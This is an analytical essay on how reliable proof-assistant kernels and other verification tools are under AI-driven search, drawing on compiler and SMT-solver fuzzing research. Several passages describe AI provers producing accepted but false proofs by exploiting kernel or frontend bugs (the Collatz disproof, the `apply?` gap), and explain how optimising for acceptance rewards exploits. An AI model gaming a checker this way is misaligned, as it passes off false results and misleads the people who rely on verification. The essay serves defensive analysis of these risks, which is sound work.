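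Engineers do the same calculation for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the rule that a critical aircraft system should fail catastrophically less than once in 10^9 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with 30-year lifetimes still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Formal libraries are growing towards sizes where a one-in-a-billion event matters. In October 2026, de Moura gave line counts for several Lean projects, including Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of mathematics. The table converts these counts to declarations, assuming ten lines per declaration, and again uses p = 10^-9.

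| Lean project | Lines | Declarations (assumed) | Chance of at least one hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 250,000 | 0.025% |
| Tau Ceti | over 3 million | 300,000 | 0.03% |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | over 13 million | 1.3 million | 0.13% |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | above 50 million | 5 million | 0.5% |
| Proposed libraries | 1 billion or more | 100 million | 9.5% |

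Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is five times as long as Mathlib. Rocq has large AI-written proofs too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system, that uses about 1.6 million lines to verify 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days and relied heavily on AI agents, though people planned the proof and wrote prompts about three times as long as the paper.

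None of these libraries comes near 10^12 declarations, but they contain only finished work, and a search can discard nearly everything it tries. Con-leche, one of Lean's new kernels, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Again assuming ten lines per declaration, that is 2,500 declarations a second. At that rate, checking 10^12 declarations would take one such machine almost 13 years, or a thousand machines less than five days.

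Language models can't work at that rate. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result cost $100 to $1,000. At $100 an attempt, 10^12 attempts would cost $100 trillion. So volume may explain the bugs a cheap random generator finds, but AI agents must have some other advantage.

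### The same bug for different users

The weakest assumption in the calculation above is that people and search processes have the same p. It ignores differences in what reliability engineers call the operational profile, which *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines as a program's inputs together with how often each one occurs. Their method draws test cases in proportion to those frequencies, and the failure rate it produces applies only to users with that profile. Littlewood and Strigini add that the same software can seem far more reliable to one user than to another. In 1993 they knew of no way to use a failure rate measured in one environment to predict the rate in another.

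In ordinary use, a proof assistant checks terms that its frontend builds when people try to prove statements they believe. Decades of such use are good evidence that it checks those terms correctly, but poor evidence about other kinds of terms.

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM (not the Mark Adams who attacked HOL Light) published the best-known data on how unevenly bugs appear. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that most records of software faults don't include how much the software was used. IBM charged customers by machine use, so Adams had both fault and usage data. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), he analysed design errors that customers reported from 1975 to 1980.

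*Software Metrics Programs*, a guide to recording defects, summarizes results for nine large systems. In each system, about 34% of the known faults caused failures that occurred on average less than once in 5,000 years of running. Probably only one customer out of many thousands ever saw such a failure. Less than 2% of the known faults caused failures that occurred more than once in five years.

Old software contains many rare faults because ordinary use exposes only the bugs that ordinary work triggers, and developers fix those. Littlewood and Strigini interpret Adams's data this way. Suppose one bug appears on average once in 5 years of running and another once in 5,000, both at random times. After 100 years of combined use, the chance that nobody has seen the first is e^-20, or about two in a billion, while for the second it is e^-0.02, or 98%. A long-used kernel should therefore contain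 mostly bugs that its users hardly ever trigger, which is consistent with the universe bugs that lasted thirteen years in Coq.

Adams's data probably understate the problem for kernels, because IBM's customers could see that something had gone wrong, while a user with a correct proof cannot. The 5,000-year figure also depends on how those customers used their machines. A program that deliberately sent strange requests to the same machines might have caused some of the failures within minutes.

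Testers already use a mild version of this effect when they choose cases that repeat each other less than real use would. Musa and Ackerman describe this as "testing compression", and in their example it doubles the rate at which failures appear. A search process that varies its inputs freely can raise that rate far more, and it can also reach bugs that ordinary users would never encounter.

### What keeps people out of the flawed region

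The Lean kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof was of the last kind. Lean's frontend blocked the input that triggered it, so p was zero for anyone writing ordinary Lean. The formula then gives zero for every n, so even the proposed billion-line libraries would not have exposed the bug if people had written them through the frontend.

That bug was not unusual. The Lean (2026) release notes for 10 August list fixes for five definite soundness bugs, all of which needed a metaprogram to trigger them. In one, an existing declaration with `_nested` in its name could clash with the similarly named internal types that the kernel creates when it processes a nested inductive type. Two of the five could get past comparator, and the other three worked only from inside the kernel's process.

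The frontend filters out malformed terms as a side effect of its ordinary work. A malformed term from an honest user is therefore accepted only if the frontend and the kernel both miss the same error. A metaprogram bypasses the frontend, so its malformed terms are accepted if the kernel alone misses the error.

Honest people also write metaprograms, since every Lean tactic is one, and their mistakes send some bad terms to the kernel. The August notes mention a bug in `grind`, an automatic proof tactic, that could treat one number as two different values and in one case produced a proof that the kernel rejected. Such accidents test the kernel a little, but the author then fixes the tactic, whereas a search process would keep trying variations until the kernel accepted one.

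Lean's developers have known for years that metaprograms can be used to fake proofs. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a thread on Lean's discussion forum, includes a history of such cases. In September 2023, Jannis Limperg used a metaprogram to create a proof of False that the axiom report did not reveal. Some users asked for restrictions on metaprogramming then, and others did after the Collatz disproof. De Moura calls the idea misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter the program's memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad declarations without help from the frontend. He is right about security, though restrictions would make accidental exploits less likely.

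People also rarely produce unusual inputs because they learn Lean from tutorials and existing libraries, and they habitually reuse definitions and proof patterns that already work. The independence assumption therefore overstates how thoroughly human use tests the kernel. If a million declarations exercised the kernel in only 10,000 distinct ways, n would be closer to 10,000, and the chance of a hit at p = 10^-9 would fall from one in a thousand to one in 100,000.

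Trail of Bits produced its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a bug in compiled string code. The bug was outside the kernel, but it shows how an input can go untested because nobody needs it. To trigger it, a user had to request one byte of a string at an astronomically large position. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations and 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on the language, but few of those users would have had any reason to make such a request.

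When every standard method fails on a lemma, a mathematician may also give up, or start to suspect that the lemma is false and look for a counterexample. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, gives three cases where AI agents did not do this. One false statement used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve. That works if the curve never rises above the rectangle's height, but the statement did not assume this. The agents reviewed their work several times without noticing the errors, and kept reporting gaps in the proofs and proposing "progressively more aggressive structural rewrites" until a person constructed counterexamples.

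The agents in those cases reported the gaps honestly, but they were putting more and more effort into statements that only an exploit could have proved.

### Keeping whatever the kernel accepts

Selecting for acceptance affects the result more than the number of candidates does. Suppose each attempt at a statement produces an honest proof with probability q and an exploit with probability e, and the kernel rejects everything else. The share of exploits among the accepted proofs is then:

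```
e / (q + e)
```

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 is an exploit (e = 10^-5), and let q be the fraction of attempts that are genuine proofs. For a routine lemma that the searcher proves half the time, q is 0.5, and about 0.002% of accepted proofs are exploits, or one in 50,000. For a famous open problem, q might be 10^-6, which raises the share to about 91%, even though the searcher and the kernel's bug are the same and only the difficulty of the theorem has changed. If the statement is false, q is zero and every accepted proof is an exploit.

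The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects whether the search finds anything. On the open problem, a person who gives up after 50 attempts has only a 0.05% chance of producing an exploit, and will almost certainly finish with no accepted proof. A program that makes a million attempts will almost certainly get one accepted, and the first accepted proof has a 91% chance of being an exploit. That chance would be the same with a tenth as many attempts.

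OpenAI's October release gives some idea of q for difficult mathematics. By Leech and colleagues' count, the model produced full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. If e were 10^-5, the expected share of exploits at that success rate would be about 0.01%. But only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so the kernel's verdict could not have determined whether most of them counted as successes.

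However, an average success rate hides the danger, because exploits would be concentrated among the problems the model could not solve. If a search made 10,000 attempts at each of the remaining 3,628 problems and kept anything Lean accepted, then with e = 10^-5 each problem would have a 9.5% chance of yielding an exploit. That would produce about 345 false solutions, almost as many as the genuine ones. Nobody knows the true value of e, which depends on the model as well as the kernel, and even the simpler p is difficult to estimate from tests. The example still shows that a value of e too small to notice on routine lemmas can spoil the results on hard ones.

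People behave much the same way when acceptance is all that counts. In November 2024, a Lean user wanted to automatically pay anyone whose proof of a given theorem passed the checker. Violeta Hernández recalled in Rute's thread that other users immediately thought of many ways to cheat. Mario Carneiro objected that Lean wasn't designed for this and that money would encourage people to look for exploits. Similar people had used Lean for years without trouble. They ordinarily want to know whether a theorem is true, so a false proof is worthless to them, but the proposed scheme would have paid as much for a false proof as for a real one.

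Selection can also produce coincidences that would almost never happen by chance. The Collatz disproof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, and de Moura found that it exploited an unrelated bug in each. If a random proof triggered each bug independently with probability 10^-9, it would trigger both with probability 10^-18, and even 10^12 random proofs would have only a one-in-a-million chance of including one that did. Yet the disproof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Ramana Kumar, who published the disproof, couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. If it had, the search was not blind, and the random model underestimates its chance of success even more.

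### Do AI provers stay close to human proofs?

Language models learn to write proofs largely from human-written proofs, and they usually write ordinary Lean text, which goes through the frontend. So one might expect them to reuse familiar patterns and avoid the flawed region about as well as people do.

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (De Moura, 2026) describes ten AI agents that spent a weekend building a small programming language with proofs of its properties. They wrote about 7,400 lines, including 52 complete theorems, and declared the language by following a pattern they found in existing examples. De Moura adds that Claude, unlike most human users, reads the documentation. In December 2025, Rute thought that exploits had been rare and that legitimate users were using AI with Lean correctly "so far".

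Suppose no input is more than k times as likely to come from an AI prover as from a person. Then the AI's chance of producing an input in the flawed region is at most k times the human chance. With k = 1,000 and a human chance of p = 10^-9, the AI's chance is at most one in a million per proof. That would be reassuring for a routine lemma with q = 0.5.

No such k exists if the AI sometimes produces inputs that people never do, because the human probability is then zero. A model could imitate people in 99,999 of every 100,000 attempts and send the kernel a malformed declaration in the other. Genuine proofs would vastly outnumber these declarations on easy theorems, but on a hard enough theorem, the malformed declarations might be the only attempts the kernel accepted. Training that rewards acceptance could also make them more common, so *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends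 the strictest possible checking in the reward signal.

A proof can also exploit a bug without looking strange. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prints an attempt by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model for writing Lean proofs, at a problem from the 1997 Putnam mathematics competition. It looks like a standard proof by induction. The inductive step runs common tactics inside `try` blocks, which let the script continue when a tactic fails. If the tactics fail, the script falls back on `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful lemma. People normally run `apply?` for a suggestion, then replace the command with the lemma it finds.

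In the version of Lean used for the test, a frontend bug let `apply?` report success while leaving the step unproved. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Lean didn't give its usual warning because the placeholder for the missing proof was combined with a mismatch in universe levels. An audit with Lean's axiom report exposed the gap. A reader who trusted the proof because it followed a familiar outline would have been wrong. The bug was not in the kernel, and one proof is not enough to tell whether the model had learned to exploit it.

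In software, there is little reason to expect an input to be safe just because it is close to a safe one. Musa and Ackerman point out that an input that works and one that fails may differ by a single bit among thousands. A model that copies a human proof and changes one argument may therefore trigger a soundness bug, even though the two proofs look almost the same.

Imitating human proofs is least likely to keep an agent away from soundness bugs when the agent is looking for one. An agent that reads the kernel's source code and writes a metaprogram to exploit a missing check has few human proofs to copy. Its knowledge of programming and security is more useful, and people have written a great deal about how to exploit software.

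## What did random testing find in compilers that programmers had missed?

Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, show what happens when people search a mature program for bugs much more intensively than its users do. Researchers have been doing this since about 2008. GCC and LLVM, the main open-source C compilers, have millions of users and had been through far more ordinary use than any proof assistant.

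Compilers fail mainly by crashing with an error, which the programmer notices at once, or by miscompiling, which means producing machine code that behaves differently from the source code. Miscompilation is the closer parallel to a soundness bug because the user gets no warning. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) notes that programmers rarely suspect the compiler when a miscompiled program behaves incorrectly.

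### Csmith

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers on random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they compared compilers with each other. If three compilers translate the same program and one translation prints a different answer from the other two, the compiler that produced it is probably at fault.

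This only works if the program has a single correct answer, and many C programs don't. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading through a null pointer, after which the compiler may do anything. In 52 further cases, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated, the compiler may choose between several options. Two correct compilers can disagree about a program that depends on any of these. Most of the 40,000 lines of Csmith, the group's program generator, exist to avoid them. It works like this:

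1. Csmith picks a construct at random from a grammar for part of C, such as a loop or an assignment, and picks or creates the variables it needs.
2. It works out what each pointer could now point to and which variables the new code could change. If the code might be unsafe, Csmith throws it away and tries again. It also wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow.
3. Once the program is complete, Csmith adds a final step that prints a checksum of the program's global variables.
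4. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Each of the five commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Of the GCC and LLVM bugs, 23 appeared even with the optimizer off, a setting programmers often use when they distrust a compiler. Each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

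Many of the bugs were simple mistakes. For example, a compiler can shorten "x equals 0 or x is less than 5" to "x is less than 5", because 0 is less than 5. LLVM applied this shortcut to "x equals 0 or x is less than −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. LLVM checked that the first number was smaller than the second, but it compared them as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a huge positive number. Faulty safety checks like this were the most common cause of the miscompilations, and a missing check also caused the Lean kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof.

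Csmith found these bugs in code that the compilers' own tests already ran. GCC's test suite executed 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 random programs raised this only to 75.58%. Yang and colleagues call this a negative result, and suspect that line counts are too crude to show what Csmith adds. Similarly, a proof library can run every line of a kernel without producing the combination of conditions that makes one of those lines wrong. Csmith produced such combinations partly by generating large programs. It found the most distinct crashes with programs averaging 81 KB, much larger than the examples people like to put in bug reports.

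The number of programs tested also mattered. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code at a rate of about one in 18,500. The rate was about one in 500,000 for LLVM 2.8, whose developers had already fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found.

### What happened to a compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. Donaldson (2026) puts the project at 42,000 lines of Coq. About 6,000 lines are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof. The other 4,000 define what programs mean in each language involved, and the proof's guarantee depends on those definitions being correct.

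Csmith found bugs in CompCert, but none in the code that the proof covered. Six were silent miscompilations in the front end, which had no proof. One version of CompCert, for instance, evaluated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in a 16-bit field. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing a number that was too large, but the assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the error. Csmith also found a handful of crashes.

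Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle end, the part that optimizes code, in about six CPU-years of testing. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a miscompilation. Le and colleagues later tested CompCert with a different method and also found problems only in the front end. CompCert's main developer responded to the Csmith reports by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

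Random testing found many bugs in GCC and LLVM that their users had missed, while the verified part of CompCert seemed to be nearly correct. That part was reliable because of a proof checked by Coq, which in 2011 still had at least three undiscovered soundness bugs dating from 2006. CompCert's developers wanted a correct proof, and there is no sign that any of those bugs affected it. This may be different when an AI writes both the compiler and the proof. Researchers have begun to test such compilers, as in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026).

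### Changing code that never runs

Le and colleagues found a way to test a compiler without comparing it to a second one. They run a program on some input, record which statements never execute, and delete some of those statements at random. If the new program prints different output on the same input, the compiler has a bug. They call this method equivalence modulo inputs because the old and new programs need to produce the same output only on the chosen inputs.

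Here is a small program of the kind they used:

```
struct rgb { char r, g, b; };

void check(struct rgb p) {
  if (p.r != 10) abort();   // never runs: may be deleted
  if (p.g != 20) abort();
  if (p.b != 30) abort();   // never runs: may be deleted
}

int main() {
  struct rgb p = {10, 20, 30};
  check(p);
}
```

All three values are correct, so the program never calls `abort`, which would stop it. Deleting any of the `abort` calls doesn't change how the program runs. But the compiler has to produce code that works for every possible value, so it analyses the shorter function differently.

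The real program came from GCC's test suite and had ten such checks. Every compiler that Le and colleagues tried compiled it correctly. Their tool, Orion, deleted five of the `abort` calls, and LLVM's C compiler, Clang, then miscompiled the result. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning". The deletions had made the function short enough for Clang to copy its body into the main program, which allowed one optimization to load the three one-byte fields as a single four-byte value. A second optimization treated this load as undefined behaviour because it ran past the end of the structure, and left out the instructions that set the fields.

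In eleven months, Le and colleagues used Orion to find 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of which were miscompilations. Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code, but most of its starting programs came from Csmith. None of those programs had triggered a bug before Orion changed them. Orion found about as many miscompilations in GCC as Csmith had found in several years, even though the developers had already fixed the ones Csmith found. So even when one kind of search no longer finds bugs in a compiler, another kind may still find many. The project's page at UC Davis later listed a total of 1,602 bugs for Orion and its successors.

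### Language models as test writers

Both compilers have had years of further fuzzing since those campaigns, but language models have still found new bugs in them. Early attempts did poorly. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) describes an earlier tool, Fuzz4All, which had a model write each test program. Only 37% of its programs were valid C, and they averaged 18 lines. It could produce about 16,000 valid programs a day, whereas Csmith can write around a million overnight. Fuzz4All found no miscompilations in C compilers.

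Ni and Li used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, only to rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects, including Linux, so that each could run on its own. This cost $394 and yielded 553,246 usable functions. An ordinary program, LegoFuzz, then combined them. For example, if one function compares x with 10 and another doubles its input, LegoFuzz can replace the 10 with a call that doubles 5. This leaves the result unchanged but gives the compiler more to analyse. By repeating this step, LegoFuzz builds programs of up to tens of thousands of lines, at about 50 programs a second.

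LegoFuzz led to 66 bug reports, 30 of them for miscompilations. Developers confirmed 58 of the bugs as new, and the other eight were duplicates of bugs that other people had found at about the same time. One miscompilation came from GCC code that dated from 2006 or earlier, so it had gone undetected through nearly two decades of use and all the earlier fuzzing. When Ni and Li tested the functions one at a time, they found no bugs. Each function was adapted from code in a real project, and the bugs appeared only when LegoFuzz combined the functions in ways that no programmer would have had a reason to. A proof could similarly combine familiar lemmas in a way that no human user would have a reason to try.

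*FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to learn from past bugs. One model reads old bug reports and describes what made each program trigger the bug, such as an out-of-range array index. A second model picks several of these descriptions and adds whatever they need to fit together, and a third writes a test program based on them. The tool favours combinations that reach new parts of the compiler. In 24 hours it caused 167 distinct crashes in GCC and LLVM, 2.78 times as many as the next-best tool. A 72-hour run led to 122 bug reports, and developers confirmed 106 of them.

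These rates are higher than Csmith's, but the counts aren't directly comparable. FeatureFuzz detects only crashes, and many of its test programs don't compile. LegoFuzz's 30 miscompilations are a better guide to what a similar search might find in a kernel. Current language models may be able to find more, since the model LegoFuzz used was small and old and didn't use the compilers' source code.

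### Do these bugs matter to anyone?

Some bugs found by compiler fuzzing also affect ordinary software, though audiences at talks on the subject often ask whether the bugs matter, since no one would write the strange programs that trigger them. Application developers independently reported at least eight of the miscompilations that Csmith had already found. One of Orion's bugs also affected the video player MPlayer, but these are a few cases out of hundreds.

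In *Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?* (2019), Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues measured how much compiler bugs affect real software. They took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Fuzzers had found 27 of them, users had reported ten, and Alive, a tool that tries to prove optimizations correct, had exposed eight. For each bug, they compiled 309 Debian packages, totalling about 10 million lines.

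The researchers studied each bug in three stages. First they altered the compiler to print a warning whenever it reached the faulty code, and another when the conditions for an error seemed to hold. Then they built each package with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix, and compared the machine code. Where it differed, they ran the package's tests on both builds. The experiments took about five months of machine time.

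| Who found the bugs | Bugs | Package builds | Reached faulty code | Possibly triggered the bug | Machine code differed | Test failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzers | 27 | 8,284 | 70% | 28% | 6% | 1 |
| Users | 10 | 3,070 | 65% | 19% | 2% | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2,472 | 43% | 13% | 7% | 0 |

Compiling ordinary software often ran the compilers' faulty code, but this rarely broke the software. Only one test failure came from a fuzzer-found bug, and it was in zsh, a command-line program. This surprised Marcozzi and colleagues, so they repeated the experiment with SQLite, a database with very thorough tests. They got one more failure, which occurred because the compiler had miscompiled the test code rather than the database.

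The researchers also inspected some of the altered machine code by hand. One bug changed the machine code of 202 of the 308 packages that compiled, but it could cause an error only in a loop that ran more times than the largest unsigned integer. None of the loops they examined could do that. Many other differences were harmless because the developers' fix had switched off some correct optimizations along with the faulty one.

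The bugs that users reported were no more harmful to other people's software than the ones that fuzzers found. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that developers of a mature compiler have already fixed the bugs that common code triggers, so users and fuzzers alike find only rare cases. This fits the IBM data on old software.

The study could have missed some damage, because the tests ran a median of only 47% of the statements in the 39 packages where this could be measured. It also examined only one mature compiler and left out bugs that appear only with unusual settings. Still, it is good evidence that miscompilations found by fuzzers rarely harm ordinary programs. By analogy, it gives some reassurance about existing proof libraries, whose authors were trying to write correct proofs.

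### When someone chooses the input

That reassurance doesn't extend to a checker that faces a search process, as one of the study's bugs shows. A fuzzer called Orange3 found LLVM bug 15940. Of the 307 packages that compiled, 158 reached the faulty code and 19 may have triggered the bug, but the machine code didn't change in any of them. Marcozzi and colleagues mention, however, that Bauer and others had already used the bug in 2015 to build a demonstration backdoor. They call such code "a compelling argument" that miscompilations matter even when they don't affect real programs.

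The percentages in the table apply to code that people wrote for some other purpose. An attacker starts from the bug and writes code that gets through every stage. A kernel also has fewer stages, because a false proof succeeds as soon as the kernel accepts it, whereas a miscompiled function does no harm until somebody runs it on an input that exposes the error.

Comparing several implementations is less reliable when someone chooses the input than when it is random. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a random program, but two separate kernels accepted the false Collatz disproof.

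Graphics compilers can receive code from strangers, because a web page can send small programs for a visitor's computer to compile and run on its graphics processor. Donaldson, who co-wrote the Debian study, helped extend equivalence modulo inputs to these compilers, and his group found bugs on every processor they tested. On a Samsung Galaxy S6, a malicious page could use one of these bugs to capture the contents of other browser tabs.

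Despite this, Donaldson writes that he is "not fully sold" on the danger of bugs in verification tools. The Debian results support him for honest users. But he also welcomes AI-written proofs because a proof checker can verify them, and to do that the checker has to correctly handle inputs that nobody wrote in good faith.

AI agents can now do some of the attacker's work. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) concerns zkVMs, systems that run a compiled program and produce a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. If the compiler has changed the program's meaning, a valid proof can certify the wrong computation. In one experiment, an agent received a known miscompilation and searched for a harmless-looking change to the source code that would preserve the program's meaning but allow an exploit after the faulty compiler had processed it. In another, an agent turned LLVM bugs into Rust programs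 that trigger them, and the researchers kept only the programs that behaved differently under the faulty and corrected compilers. Both experiments fitted within a ChatGPT subscription costing about €180 a month.

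## What has fuzzing found in solvers, verifiers and proof checkers?

Researchers have used the same kinds of testing on programs that certify results. Many of these programs rely on an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Two of the best-known solvers are Z3, which Lean's creator de Moura co-wrote, and cvc5, the successor to CVC4.

A program verifier uses a solver to look for failures. To check that some code never writes past the end of an array, for example, the verifier gives the solver constraints describing a run in which it does. If the constraints are satisfiable, the solver usually supplies values for the variables, which anyone can check by substituting them in. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the verifier concludes that no such run exists and approves the code. A wrong "unsatisfiable" can therefore make the verifier approve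 faulty code, and it leaves no values to check. This is much like a kernel accepting a proof of a false statement. Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, call such solver bugs critical.

### Catching a wrong answer

A tester who writes a formula at random doesn't know whether it is satisfiable. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, got around this by merging two formulas whose answers they already knew. Donaldson repeats an example from their work:

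```
Formula A:  x > 0  and  x > 1
Formula B:  y < 0  and  y < 1
Fused:      x > 0  and  z - y > 1  and  z - x < 0  and  y < 1
```

The new variable z stands for x + y, so z − y equals x and z − x equals y. The values x = 2 and y = −1 satisfy formulas A and B, and with z = 1 they also satisfy the fused formula. The solver has to reason about three linked variables, and if it returns "unsatisfiable", it has a bug. To fuse two unsatisfiable formulas, the tester joins them with "or" and adds the condition z = x + y, which keeps the result unsatisfiable.

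Mansur and colleagues' tool STORM starts from a formula and a set of values for its variables. It breaks the formula into pieces, works out which are true for those values, and combines them using "and" and "not". It keeps each combination that is true and negates each one that is false, so the original values satisfy everything in the new formula. One such formula amounted to "not B, and not (not A and B), and A". One of Z3's simplification procedures got it wrong but handled the equivalent "not B and A" correctly. The procedure's developer thought the test had come from a tool he wrote for his PhD, so generated formulas don't always look artificial.

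Testers can also compare two solvers' answers without knowing the correct one. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) did this with OpFuzz, a tool of only 212 lines of code. It takes existing formulas and swaps one operator for another that accepts and returns the same types. Two swaps turned 2a/a > a·a > 1 into 2a/a = a/a = 1. The standard language for SMT solvers leaves the result of dividing by zero open, so a = 0 satisfies the new formula if 0/0 is taken to be 1. Any other value of a gives 2 = 1. Z3 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable".

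| Tool | How it detects a wrong answer | Bugs | Soundness bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YinYang (semantic fusion) | Merges two formulas with known answers | 45 | 29 (64%) |
| STORM | Builds formulas that known values satisfy | 29 | 29 (100%) |
| OpFuzz | Swaps operators and compares solvers | 819 | 184 (22%) |

The percentages mostly reflect what each tool looks for. All 29 of STORM's bugs, found in three of the seven solvers tested, are wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. OpFuzz's total includes crashes and cases where the solver supplied values that don't satisfy the formula. Its soundness bugs also include wrong "satisfiable" answers, which are easier to catch.

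We can compare how many soundness bugs were reported in solvers before and after these campaigns, which we can't do for proof assistants. Between April 2015 and October 2019, before anyone had fuzzed Z3 on this scale, people reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in it. For CVC4, they reported fewer than 50 in just over nine years. They found nearly all of these through applications that used the solvers. In one year, OpFuzz exposed 157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4, roughly five times the earlier rate for each. So the earlier solver counts were low largely because of a lack of searching. Solvers are much larger than proof-assistant kernels, though, so the same may not be true of the smallest kernels.

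### Newer solver fuzzers

A short formula can expose a bug. Winterer and Su (2024) generated formulas systematically from a grammar, and one of them revealed a critical soundness bug in cvc5. Its only constraint was tan(sin(sin(a))) > a, where a is a whole number.

Language models have helped testers keep up with new solver features. When testers ask a model to write formulas directly, about half are invalid. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) instead had a model read the solvers' documentation and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. They tested each program on 20 samples and sent any error messages back to the model, for up to ten rounds. The fuzzer then worked without the model, inserting the generated pieces into the outlines of existing formulas and comparing solvers' answers. This led to 45 bug reports for Z3 and cvc5, of which developers confirmed 43 and fixed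 40. One of the cvc5 bugs appeared only when the formula introduced a variable that it never used.

Z3 still had soundness bugs in late 2026. Philipp found in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) that Z3, with its default settings, returned "unsatisfiable" for three constraints that the set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies. The constraints were that a set B contains 0, that all its elements are among 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the union of B with itself has four elements.

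### Program verifiers and hardware checkers

Csmith's random C programs have also been used to test Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code. Donaldson reports that this led developers to find and fix fifty bugs in Frama-C. Frama-C's analysis also exposed bugs in Csmith, since some of the generated programs contained undefined behaviour that Csmith was supposed to avoid.

Researchers have fuzzed both the verifier and the compiler of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman, 2026) describes three of the tools they used. XDsmith tests the verifier by generating programs whose correct verification result is known in advance. The other two, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, mainly look for miscompilation by translating a program into several languages and comparing the results. A miscompiled Dafny program can behave incorrectly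 even though its source code has a valid proof.

Nauta and colleagues fuzzed VerCors, a verifier for several programming languages, looking only for crashes, not soundness bugs. Their experiments still show how much the form of the input matters. A fuzzer that mutated raw input without using the grammar found no bugs, because the parser rejected most of what it produced. Fuzzers that used the grammar got further and caused several crashes. One crash happened only with C++ names made up only of the letters u and l. A kernel fuzzer would similarly need to produce terms well formed enough to reach the code that checks proofs.

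Hardware companies use equivalence checkers to prove that a chip design does the same thing as a higher-level description of it, and they trust the results enough to approve designs based on them. Donaldson and his colleagues tested commercial checkers with Equifuzz, which generates complicated designs that are known to be equivalent to trivial ones.

Suppose Equifuzz generates a long design that always outputs 5, and the checker fails to prove that this design matches one that just outputs 5. This is a completeness bug. The checker's counterexample might show that it calculated an output of 7. The tester can then ask it to prove that the long design always outputs 7. If the checker accepts this false claim, the same error has become a soundness bug. Donaldson says this conversion is often possible, and that Equifuzz found several bugs of both kinds, which the vendors have since fixed.

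The same trick could work on a proof assistant if its kernel rejects a correct proof because it miscalculates the value of an expression. An attacker could then try to prove that the expression equals the wrong value. This would not work if the kernel rejected the proof only because it was too strict or ran out of memory. When honest users report a completeness bug, it is therefore worth checking whether the same cause also produces a soundness bug.

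### A proof checker inside Linux

Linux lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the core of the operating system. It first checks each program for safety, but the check is crude and rejects some safe programs. A research system called BCF lets the user supply a proof, usually generated by cvc5, that the operation Linux flagged is harmless. A checker with about 5,500 lines of C code then accepts or rejects the proof. Because the proof comes from the user, the checker has to be secure against proofs written to exploit it.

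*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 bugs in this checker, found during work on a verified replacement built using Lean. It lists 11 as soundness problems and two as memory errors.

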